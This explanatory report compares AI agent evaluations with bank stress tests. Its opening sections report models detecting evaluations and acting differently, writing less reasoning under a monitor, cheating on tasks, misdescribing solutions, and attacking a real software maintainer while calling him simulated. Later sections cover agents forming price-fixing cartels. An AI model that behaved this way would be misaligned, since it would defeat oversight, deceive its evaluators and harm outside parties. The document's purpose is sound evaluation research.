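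Small details can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. Snorkel's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) describes how Fable 5, working on a task from this benchmark for programming agents, noticed that the task matched a real change to the open-source program Immich and then considered looking up the original solution. The benchmark's developers write there that no benchmark is entirely free of such leaks. Inconsistent responses from an agent's tools can also give a test away, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

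In some tests, models now very often consider whether they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests the institute ran before models were released. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The figure includes runs in which the model raised the possibility without settling it, so it doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 concluded that it was being tested, or whether it changed its behaviour.

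Anthropic has a measure of test awareness that is more closely tied to behaviour. In each audit, investigators examine the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signs are connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). With some justice, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

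Counts of how often models recognise a test probably miss some cases if they rely on written reasoning. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra could presumably also recognise a test without writing that down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning after they were told that a monitor was watching.

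### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A count of how often an agent notices it is being tested matters little if noticing doesn't change how it behaves. There is good evidence that some models notice tests and behave the same way regardless.

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, which had access to the open internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project that a real person maintained, while describing that person as simulated.

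Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this case with a simulator in place of the internet. They restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work, just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Once about four had been added, the model usually answered, if asked, that the attack was harmful and outside its task. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 statements.

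The result clearly shows that the model's answers did not predict its actions. It is weaker evidence that belief has no effect on those actions, because the statements may have changed the answers without changing the assumption that guided the attack. During the attacks, Mythos 5 often still wrote that its targets were simulated, giving reasons the researchers judged invalid. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers routinely use such files. When the researchers added an explicit order not to attack, the model obeyed in 22 of 25 runs.

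peralice (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, giving two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with one added sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
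| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The Fable 5.1 result supports the view that awareness changes little, but it does not rule out a small effect. A researcher would need roughly 2,400 runs with the line and as many without it to reliably distinguish a true fall of four points from chance. Fable 5.2, the newer model, cheated about a fifth as often with the line as without it.

The post describes its findings as tentative, and they come from one task. The added line also both identifies the situation as a test and hints that conduct is what counts, and a model might treat that hint as an instruction. A third version of the prompt, with a line describing the benchmark as a measure of speed, would help separate the two effects.

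Other results for Fable 5.2 fit the idea that it behaves best where it can see a trap. In environments designed to tempt agents to cheat, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the next-best model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. In the tempting environments, the model had misdescribed its own solution in some runs that at first looked like false alarms.

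AISI faced the same difficulty when it tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. It counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct, while the newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-5.5 also scored 0%, but mainly because it ran into practical obstacles, so its score isn't evidence of restraint.

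The objection therefore holds for some models and fails for at least one of the newest. An evaluator can't assume that it holds for the next model, and an error here can be large. Let a be the share of runs in which an agent takes its situation for a test. Then

measured failure rate = a × (failure rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

Suppose the hospital agents cause a shortage in 1% of runs when they suspect a test and in 10% when they don't. If they suspect a test in 96% of the evaluator's runs, the measured rate is 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.4%. If they suspect a test in only 5% of real shortages, the true rate is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%. The evaluator would see about 3 failures in 200 runs, while the hospitals would see about 19 in 200 real shortages.

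If the two failure rates were equal, the value of a would not matter. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance. A developer can train for it, and Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models encourage it. But an average effect of zero does not prove that an agent has this property. If awareness prevents ten failures in one kind of situation and causes ten in another, the total stays the same even though the agent's behaviour has changed in both.

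### Why a secret test can still look like a test

A bank gains nothing just from knowing that it is being tested, so a regulator can stop it from preparing for a scenario by keeping the scenario secret until the balance-sheet date has passed. An evaluator can stop a developer from preparing in the same way, but the agent reads the scenario as soon as the test begins. In the hospital test, an agent could recognise a previously secret scenario as artificial if the wholesaler answered every message within a second, exactly 560 doses arrived each day for 30 days, and no doctor ever complained.

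| Form of gaming | Who does it | Does hiding the scenario help? | Does a realistic setting help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on test items | Developer | Yes, until the items leak | No |
| Reporting the best version | Developer | Little, if the developer can take the test repeatedly | No |
| Exploiting the scorer | Agent | Little: the agent can look for weaknesses during the run | Little: the weakness lies in the scoring |
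| Recognising the test | Agent | Only if the agent would otherwise know the scenario from training | Yes |

Secrecy and realism can also conflict. The easiest way to make a scenario realistic is to copy a real event, but the model may have read about a well-known event in training. The programming task that Fable 5 traced to Immich was realistic because it came from a real project, which is also why the model recognised it. Private records, such as a hospital's order history, would avoid this conflict if the hospital agreed to share them.

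Realism can also conflict with safety. AISI's cybersecurity challenge was realistic partly because agents could reach the open internet, and they used that access to act against real people. AISI no longer gives agents this access by default, and it ran its later experiments entirely in simulation. But in 89% of its runs in the 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. The researchers left it out of the replay of the original incident because its simulation awareness was so high.

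Even a perfectly realistic test would not help with an agent that mistakes real events for tests, as Mythos 5 did with the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the agent writes that its surroundings are simulated. If a hospital agent empties the wholesaler's stock and says the patients are not real, the evaluator should count the failure, because the agent might say the same in a real shortage.

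## How a common test can make the tested alike

Preparing for a stress test can make a bank look safer than it is. If many banks prepare for the same test, they may also end up owning the same assets. Each bank can then be safer than before, even as the chance that they all fail together goes up. Researchers call this a monoculture, after a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

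### Why banks converge

Imagine ten banks of equal size. Five lend to businesses and would fail in a recession, which comes in 4% of years. The other five lend to farmers and would fail in a drought, which comes in 2% of years. A regulator tests all ten against a recession, and the business lenders respond by switching to farm loans. Every bank then passes the test, and the average number of failures drops from 0.3 a year to 0.2. But before the switch, all ten would have failed together only if a recession and a drought came in the same year, which happens in 0.08% of years if the two are unrelated. Now all ten fail in any drought, so a total collapse is 25 times as likely.

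In *United They Fall*, Gandhi and Purnanandam (2023) model the choice each bank faces. A bank divides its money between two assets. One is more exposed to the recession in the test, and both carry risks that the test leaves out. Each bank also earns more on the kind of lending it knows best, which keeps banks different when there is no test. Under the test, a bank moves money out of the recession-prone asset until

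return given up on the last dollar moved = pressure from the test × severity of the scenario × volatility of the tested risk × difference in exposure to it

This formula leaves out the untested risks, so a bank may move into an asset that is riskier overall. But banks don't always converge. If the tested risk is small, they still choose their assets largely by skill, whereas if failing the test is very costly, they give up their specialities and crowd into the same asset.

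Banks can also become more alike because they fear being wrongly labelled risky. In *Stress tests and model monoculture*, Rhee and Dogra (2024) ask whether a regulator should publish results when its information is imperfect. Publishing restores investors' confidence in banks but labels some healthy banks as risky. Banks therefore choose portfolios that the regulator considers safe, and the financial system becomes less diversified.

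For example, a sound bank might earn 10 more from shipping loans than from mortgages. The regulator wrongly labels 20% of sound shipping lenders as risky but only 2% of sound mortgage lenders, and the label costs a bank 100. The expected cost of being mislabeled is therefore 18 higher for shipping loans, which outweighs the extra 10 they earn, so the bank switches to mortgages.

An earlier draft, *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* by Dogra and Rhee (2017), identifies a timing problem. Once banks have chosen their portfolios, the regulator always does best to publish the test results, because withholding them can no longer make the portfolios more diverse. A regulator that could commit to a policy beforehand would sometimes withhold them, but without that commitment, banks that expect publication will choose similar portfolios.

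Keeping the supervisory model secret may not stop banks from becoming alike. *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2020) presents a model in which banks converge without coordinating or seeing the regulator's equations, as long as they share the same beliefs about those equations. These banks also avoid assets whose treatment in the test is hard to predict, so secrecy can itself make them more alike.

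### Tested banks in the United States

Gandhi and Purnanandam looked for convergence in share prices, since banks with similar risks should gain and lose value on the same days. They used data from 1995 to 2020 on 50 US banks above the size threshold for stress tests and 172 below it. For each pair of banks, they removed market-wide movements and measured the correlation of what was left. They dated the start of formal testing to 2013.

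The average correlation between bank shares was about 0.13 before 2013 and reached about 0.40 by the end of 2019. Other financial firms, such as insurers, showed no such rise. But the tests probably did not cause most of the increase. In the simplest comparison, the correlation rose by 0.29 among tested banks and by 0.19 among untested ones, a difference of 0.10 attributable to the tests. Adjusting for size, leverage and the year reduces that difference to 0.07. The rest of the increase must come from something that also affected untested banks, perhaps the long period of very low interest rates.

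Other results link the banks' growing similarity more directly to the tests. After eight banks failed a test or passed only conditionally, their correlation with other tested banks rose by a further 0.04. The theory predicts this, because failing a test gives a bank more reason to conform, though eight banks are a small sample. Among the 18 banks whose results the Federal Reserve published from the start, the standard deviation of the lowest projected capital ratios fell from over 2 percentage points in 2013 to just over 1 in 2018. Tested banks also became more exposed than untested ones to a risk that is statistically unrelated to the variables in the test scenarios.

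Share prices partly reflect what investors believe, so it helps to look at the loans themselves. *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2025) concludes that stress testing made the largest US banks' portfolios more alike. It also finds the shift among assets that count equally towards ordinary capital requirements, so those requirements don't explain it.

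For the 2020 version, Bräuning and Fillat scored how similarly each pair of 19 tested banks divided their money among kinds of assets between 2011 and 2016. The score rose by about 6%, but it hardly changed among large untested banks. The tested banks' business loans also became more similar, by about 10% when grouped by credit rating or by region, and by about 5% when grouped by industry.

The banks with the worst results changed the most. After a test, the quarter of banks with the largest projected falls in capital became about 6% more similar to the better half of banks, relative to the others, and about 15% more similar to the best tenth. This is good evidence that banks were responding to the test, since a general trend would not make the worst performers more like the best ones in particular.

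Individual banks became more diversified over the same years, but the banking system became more concentrated. This can happen if three banks of equal size, one lending only to property, one to farming and one to shipping, all switch to the same mix of 60% property, 20% farming and 20% shipping. Each bank is now more diversified, but property's share of the system's loans has risen from a third to 60%. Bräuning and Fillat point out that the more concentrated system isn't necessarily riskier, because banks may have concentrated on safer borrowers. But if those borrowers get into trouble, many banks will lose money at once, and forced sales of the same assets can deepen their losses.

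All of this happened while the Federal Reserve kept its equations secret. Publishing the equations gives banks a more precise common target, but these studies can't show how much more alike the banks will become as a result.

### Why European banks may differ

In Europe, tested banks became slightly less alike, according to Barbieri and colleagues' European Central Bank study of window dressing. Similarity fell most among the banks that did worst in the tests, whereas in the United States the worst performers became more like the best. For business loans, similarity fell around the 2021 test, but the 2023 results are mixed and include some temporary increases.

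One possible reason is that European banks use their own models, so they have no common model to suit. Glasserman and Li (2023) note in *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* that the Federal Reserve applies the same models to every bank, although some banks say the models don't suit their business. According to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, US reforms have also reduced the need for most banks to produce their own projections. In *Stress testing convergence*, Gutierrez Gallardo warns that as banks manage their capital to match the Federal Reserve's projections, the fate of the whole system increasingly depends on its models.

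Changes in the scenarios may matter too. Europe's 2021 test used a scenario of a long pandemic with low interest rates, while the 2023 test used one of persistent inflation and high rates. A portfolio arranged for the first could do badly in the second, so banks had less reason to converge on one kind of portfolio. European results also feed into capital requirements less mechanically than American ones, so banks face less pressure to conform.

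But the American and European findings may not conflict. The American studies cover the years when regular testing was new, while the European study covers the months around two tests that came more than a decade after the first. European banks could have converged before 2021 and then drifted slightly apart. Researchers could check this by measuring how similar European banks have been since before the first tests. They could also isolate the effect of the models by comparing European banks that use similar models with those that don't.

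### Shared mistakes among language models

AI agents can become alike in more ways than banks can. Two agents may run on the same model, or on different models that learned from much of the same text. Their developers may also have tuned them to do well on the same benchmark, which influences developers much as a common stress test influences banks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. In one data set, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

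Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. In the first data set, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to agreement, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 5. A hospital group that buys the best agent from each of five companies may therefore get less variety than it expects. Shared mistakes also affect tests in which one model grades another, because the grader marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer.

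More recent work finds the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from research on different questions.

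*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both how often two agents fail together and how often their wrong answers match. It divides the number of cases where both give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Suppose two agents each fail 10 of 100 tasks and always give the same wrong answer when both fail. If they share one failure, the result is 1 ÷ 19, or 5%. If they share eight, it is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. Their rate of agreement when both fail is 100% in either case, so that rate alone does not show how often they fail together.

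None of these studies isolates the effect of a shared benchmark. Accurate models may make the same mistakes because their developers tuned them for the same tests, because they learned from the same text, or because only confusing questions are left for them to get wrong. A researcher could tune several copies of a model on one benchmark and several others each on a different benchmark, then compare how often the models within each group fail on the same new tasks.

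### How much agreement is too much

Some agreement arises only because questions vary in difficulty. Two students who never meet will both get the easy questions right and struggle with the hard ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that any claim of "too much" agreement depends on how much agreement the researcher expected. The paper reuses data from the 2025 study, which Garg also worked on.

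If two models each answer 70% of questions correctly, their errors are unrelated, and all questions are equally hard, both will be right or both wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions. But if each is right on 90% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half, with errors still unrelated within each half, they will agree on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. A researcher who ignores difficulty would see 8 points of excess agreement, even though the models have in common only which questions they find hard.

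When Jo and colleagues included question difficulty in the baseline, the excess agreement between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. However, researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, so monoculture is hardest to detect where it is most complete. In a sample of only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost independent, and the correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers. In the larger and more varied data set, models still clustered by developer and model family in a way that difficulty did not explain, which Jo and colleagues accept as evidence of some monoculture.

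They advise choosing a varied set of models, justifying the baseline, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines. The same caution applies to a hiring simulation in the 2025 study. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. But some applicants were probably a poor match for the job, and careful human recruiters would have turned many of them down too.

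A joint failure does the same harm to the people who rely on the agents whatever its cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. If five agents miss a fault because it is hard to see, buying agents from other developers will help little, and the hospital needs a better way to detect the fault. If they miss it because they learned the same wrong rule, an agent with different training could catch it.

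### Five agents and one fault

Suppose five agents check every batch of a drug, and a faulty batch reaches patients only if all five miss the fault. Each agent misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, all five miss a given fault with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a blind spot that all five share, such as a kind of label that was wrong in their common training data. All five then miss the fault in about 8% of cases, which makes a joint failure 8,000 times as likely.

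| Share of faulty batches | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| A given agent misses the fault | 10% | 10% |
| At least one agent misses it | 41% | 18% |
| All five miss it | 0.001% | 8% |

An evaluator who tests the agents separately gets the same 10% in both columns. One who counts how often the agents disagree may prefer the group with the blind spot, because it seems more consistent. To find the difference, the evaluator has to give all five agents the same faulty batches and count the batches that all five miss. Out of 200, the group with the blind spot would miss about 16 and the other group almost certainly none, provided that the batches include the faults the first group can't see.

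Adding a sixth agent with the same blind spot would leave the joint failure rate at about 8%, even if it missed only 10% of faults. An agent that missed 20% of faults, but independently of the others, would cut the rate to about 1.6%. An evaluator who compared the two agents by their individual scores would pick the first, even though the second would improve the system more.

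## Losses that arise between banks, and between agents

The five drug-checking agents failed together because they had the same blind spot. A group can also fail without any shared fault, when one member's reaction to a shock harms the others. Economists call this spread of losses contagion. Testing each member separately can't detect contagion, because the other members don't react during the test.

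### Three banks that each pass

Three banks each own $100 billion of the same bond, funded by $92 billion of debt and $8 billion of equity. The regulator requires equity of at least 4% of assets, without risk weights, but the managers like to stay at 8%. The price of the bond then falls by 3%. Each bank now has $5 billion of equity and $97 billion of bonds, a ratio of 5.2%, so it passes.

The managers now want to get back to 8%. With $5 billion of equity, a bank can hold 5 ÷ 0.08 = $62.5 billion of bonds, so it sells $34.5 billion to repay debt. Every $1 billion sold, by any bank, lowers the price by a further 0.03%.

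| Who sells | Further fall in price | Equity left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (any bank) | 0% | $5.0 billion | 5.2% |
| One bank (the seller) | 1.0% | $4.0 billion | 6.5% |
| All three (each bank) | 3.1% | $2.0 billion | 3.3% |

A bank that sells alone becomes safer. But if all three banks sell, they put $103.5 billion of bonds on the market, each loses another $3 billion, and all fall below the minimum.

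The example applies the further price fall to a bank's whole holding, including the bonds it is selling. If the banks sold gradually and got better prices for the first bonds than for the last, each would end at about 4.2%, just above the minimum. The result also depends on the size of the price effect. If the price fell by 0.02% for each $1 billion sold, all three banks would survive with 4.9%.

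The managers are acting sensibly, because selling raises a bank's own ratio whatever the others do. If the other two banks sell, for example, a bank that doesn't sell ends with a ratio of 3.1%, slightly lower than if it had sold too. But all three would be safer if none of them sold.

### How a model passes losses from bank to bank

A system-wide stress test starts with the losses from an ordinary test and then lets the members react. Their reactions cause new losses, which cause new reactions, and the model repeats this until no new losses arise.

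Some losses travel through direct exposures, such as loans between banks. A fourth bank that owns none of the bonds might have lent $3 billion to each of the other three. If all three fail and repay nothing, it loses $9 billion, which would wipe out $8 billion of equity. Other losses travel through common holdings, as in the forced sale. Models often represent these with a simple price rule:

price after sales = price before × (1 − β × share of the market sold)

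With β at 1, selling 5% of all the bonds in existence lowers their price by 5%.

The model also needs behavioural rules for when a bank reacts and what it does first, and these can matter as much as the exposures. For example, a bank that needs cash might sell bonds, which hurts everyone who owns them, or stop renewing its loans to another bank, which then needs cash itself.

Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues (2020) built a model of this kind for European banks in *Foundations of system-wide financial stress testing with heterogeneous institutions*. In this agent-based model, each bank follows its own rules, and the banks' interactions produce the result for the system. The researchers used the losses from the 2018 EU-wide test, scaled up and down, as the first shock. Banks in the model react once they have used up half their capital or liquidity buffers. The model lacked data on who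 had lent to whom, so the researchers drew the network of loans at random and ran each case 100 times.

With losses half as large as in the 2018 test, the bank-by-bank calculation showed no systemic event, which the study defines as the failure of at least 5% of the banks. The system-wide result depended on what happened to banks that failed. When they dumped their assets and their lenders recovered nothing, about 90% of banks failed in an average systemic event. When the authorities closed failing banks without harming others, about 10% did, because banks that had not yet failed were selling assets or cutting loans to protect their ratios.

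The channels also made one another worse. In a version with larger buffers, losses on loans between banks produced a failure measure of about 20% by themselves, and each of the other channels alone produced zero. With all the channels running together, the measure was about 80%, so adding up the separate results would have missed most of the damage.

These numbers are not forecasts, and Farmer and colleagues don't present them that way. The model probably overstates contagion, because its banks can't find new lenders, no bargain hunter buys the bonds, and the central bank does nothing. The measure is also an average over systemic events only, so it gives the size of a collapse but not its likelihood.

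Contagion shrinks when banks are willing to let their buffers fall, a finding that applies directly to the three banks. If their managers had accepted 5.2% for a while, nobody would have sold. But regulation can discourage this. A large US bank that falls below its full requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses, which gives its managers a reason to sell early.

### Can a harsher scenario make up for missing contagion?

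The Federal Reserve's test leaves out the contagion that would follow if several large banks came under stress at once. Barr acknowledges the gap and argues that the models should be conservative elsewhere to compensate.

Adding a fixed safety margin for contagion is better than ignoring it, but it is hard to know how large the margin should be. In the study by Farmer and colleagues, the full shock of 2018 gave a failure measure of about 10% when each bank was tested separately. With contagion and disorderly failures, a quarter of that shock gave about 50%. Contagion can set in suddenly once enough banks start to react, and that point depends on how the banks are connected and how the authorities deal with failures. A fixed margin could therefore be far too large for one banking system and far too small for another.

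European Central Bank staff found a much smaller effect. Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test*, connected 96 banks with insurers and 21,000 investment funds, using actual data on what they owned and owed. The first shock lowered the banks' average capital ratio by 2.39 percentage points. Second-round effects lowered it by another 0.29 points, increasing the loss by 12%.

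Part of the difference is that the selling in the ECB's exercise came mainly from funds. Securities exposed to market prices make up 81% of the funds' assets but only 15% of the banks', so the banks were affected mostly indirectly. The 12% may even be too high, because funds in the model use little of their cash to pay departing investors and never restrict withdrawals. In that scenario, testing the banks separately would have caught most of the average loss, but banks with large trading businesses lost more in the second round.

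### Asking firms what they would do

All these models share the weakness that the modeller decides how everyone behaves. The most direct remedy is to ask the firms what they would do. The Bank of England (2024) did this in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which it describes as the first exercise of its kind in the world. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses.

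The scenario lasted ten business days. Yields on UK government bonds (gilts) rose by 1.15 percentage points, and the extra yield that investors demand on sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.30 points. A hedge fund outside the exercise defaulted. In the first round, each firm worked out its losses and reported what it would sell, buy or borrow. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the whole market and looked for plans that contradicted each other. It then worsened the scenario to reflect the firms' combined actions and asked the firms whether they would change their plans.

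The gilt market coped with sales of about £4.7 billion by investors other than banks, and banks and hedge funds bought most of these gilts. But the sales used up 70% of what the banks were willing to take on before they wanted better terms, and another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

Corporate bonds did worse. Banks were willing to hold about £4 billion of them, which left around £3 billion of sell orders without a buyer. Even after the Bank lowered prices for the second round, about £2 billion remained unsold. Many sellers hardly responded to the price. Some pension schemes, for example, had agreed in advance which assets their fund managers would sell to raise cash.

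The exercise also exposed a misunderstanding about repo, a kind of short-term loan secured on bonds. More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo to meet at least some urgent cash needs. The banks' answers implied that, for over a third of those managers, every participating bank would have turned down at least one of their funds. Each plan was reasonable, since a bank has good reason to lend less after a hedge fund defaults, so testing the fund or the bank separately would have found nothing wrong.

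The firms amplified the first shock, but the Bank of England found no evidence that falling corporate bond prices would set off significant further sales. The spiral of sales and price falls that some models produce did not appear.

Firms might not do in a crisis what they say they would do in an exercise. In 2022, pension schemes and the funds that hedge their interest-rate risk sold about £38 billion of gilts within three weeks, after a rise in yields only slightly larger than the one in the scenario. Those funds have since built up larger buffers and reduced their borrowing, which may well explain why they expected to sell so much less in the exercise. But people also tend to expect to be calmer in a crisis than they are. The Bank of England itself notes that bankers might be more cautious about buying in a real crisis.

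The results can also go out of date quickly. The exercise used positions from the end of October 2023, when hedge funds lent more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. A year later they were large net borrowers. The Bank estimated that, with those later positions, a similar shock and a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds could add as much as £5 billion of gilt sales, more than doubling the total.

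*System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 by staff of the Banque de France and the Bank of England, describes problems with both methods. Models tend to average out differences between firms, so they can miss the extreme reactions that drive a crisis. Their price rules don't specify who buys the assets, and are least reliable for very large sales. Firms may take less care over an exercise that has no consequences for them, and some important firms don't take part because they are foreign or unregulated. The report favours combining the two methods, so that firms say how they would act and a model adds up their actions and simulates what follows.

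That answer to the criticism is good but incomplete. The Bank of England has since built models that reproduce the main drivers of trading in its exercise, but matching what firms said they would do is a weaker check than matching what they did in 2022. Two other exercises should add evidence. A French one that began in October 2025 gives firms the price moves without the cause, to see how they react. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*, with 46 participants, is due to produce its final report in 2027.

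### Three ways for agents to fail as a group

Evaluators of AI agents can put the agents together and watch, so they don't have to rely on interviews. This was still unusual in early 2025, when Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation, although the systems would soon be interacting. The paper sorts group failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

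| Failure | What happens | Example in a drug shortage | A joint measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two hospitals could help a third, and each leaves it to the other | Requests for help that nobody meets |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Each agent hoards for its own patients | Doses missed across all hospitals |
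| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Two wholesalers' agents keep the price high | Price compared with the competitive price |

The three banks are a case of conflict, because each protects its own ratio at the others' expense. Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can cause such failures. Two of them appear in the banking examples. One is private information, as when funds did not know how little the banks would lend, and the other is feedback between members that adapt to one another. The remaining five are the pattern of connections, pressures from training and competition, the difficulty of making credible promises, goals or abilities that only the group has, and new openings for attack.

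The remedy depends on the type of failure. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing large groups of agents, argues that shared standards and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, because all the agents do better when they coordinate. Conflict and collusion are harder to deal with because the agents involved benefit from them. The paper concludes that under some conditions agents will drift into conflict or collusion regardless of their safety training.

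The first part of this is convincing. Better communication would not have saved the three banks, because each would still have gained by selling. The conclusion about training goes too far, at least for today's agents. Gray Swan's cheating rates show that models differ a great deal in how they respond to the same temptations. But those tests used ordinary tasks, and competition among agents could weaken restraint that holds up elsewhere.

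### Collusion that looks like success

Economists often study collusion in a Cournot market, where rivals choose how much to sell and the total determines the price. Two agents might face the rule

price = 120 − total quantity sold

with no costs. If each does the best it can given the other's quantity, both sell 40. If they collude, both sell 30.

| | Each agent sells | Price | Each agent earns |
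|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Colluding | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |

An evaluator who scores each agent on its profit will conclude that the colluding pair is better at business. To see the harm, the evaluator has to look at the price, for instance with this measure:

degree of collusion = (observed price − competitive price) ÷ (cartel price − competitive price)

At a price of 55, the result is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. The measure works even if the agents never exchange a message, or hide their messages in innocent-looking text (steganography). But it requires the evaluator to know the competitive price, which is easy in a simulated market, where the evaluator wrote the rule, and hard in a real one.

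Agents do collude in simulations. In Vending-Bench, they formed price-fixing cartels, which their emails revealed. An evaluator who relies only on emails, though, will miss agents that have learned to keep prices high without discussing them.

*Institutional AI* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, examines collusion in Cournot markets and describes work by Idowu and colleagues on borrowing remedies from competition law, including fines, leniency for members who report a cartel, audits and changes to the market itself. Several of these remedies fit agents poorly, because it may be unclear which agent, developer or user is responsible, and because a penalty has little effect on an agent that can return under another identity. Evaluators also have to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation, such as hospital agents lending each other doses.

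### One error and seven sensible reactions

A small mistake can spread through a group even when nobody colludes. Suppose the wholesaler in the hospital example has its usual 800 doses a day and rations them in proportion to orders whenever orders exceed that. On the first day, one of the eight agents mistakenly orders 300 doses instead of 100. Orders total 1,000, so each hospital gets 80% of what it asked for, and the other seven receive 80 doses each.

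Six of those seven agents follow a rule that sounds reasonable, which is to double their next order whenever they receive less than they ordered. The seventh keeps ordering 100, as does the agent that made the mistake.

| Day | Total orders | Share of each order filled | Doses for a hospital that doubles | Doses for the one that never changed its order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 80% | 80 | 80 |
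| 2 | 1,400 | 57% | 114 | 57 |
| 3 | 2,600 | 31% | 123 | 31 |

By the third day, the hospital whose agent never changed its order gets less than a third of what it needs. The wholesaler has delivered a normal 800 doses every day, and the original mistake lasted only one day. If the evaluator had tested a doubling agent alone, with a wholesaler that had stock to spare, the rule would have made up the shortfall and done no harm.

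As with the forced sale, the damage comes from the reactions, so a more accurate agent would not eliminate it. An agent that made fewer mistakes would start fewer cascades, but a late truck could still start one. The wholesaler could stop the cascade by capping each hospital's orders at its normal use.

### Do individual scores predict group results?

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that collusion, cascading failures and leaks of information between agents "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". This is too strong as a general rule, because an agent that often misreads its stock when alone will also do so in a group, and the evaluator can reject it without a group test. A good individual score is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because the reactions that cause these failures may never occur when the agent is alone.

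Vaid's two cheating rates, 33% with an empty team record and 94% after a teammate's accepted cheat, give an idea of how large the gap can be. Suppose five such agents work in turn, each reading the record first, and that agents who see only honest work cheat as often as those with an empty record. The first agent then cheats 33% of the time, but the fifth does so 82% of the time, because the record by then probably contains an accepted cheat. The group average is 62%, nearly twice the individual rate.

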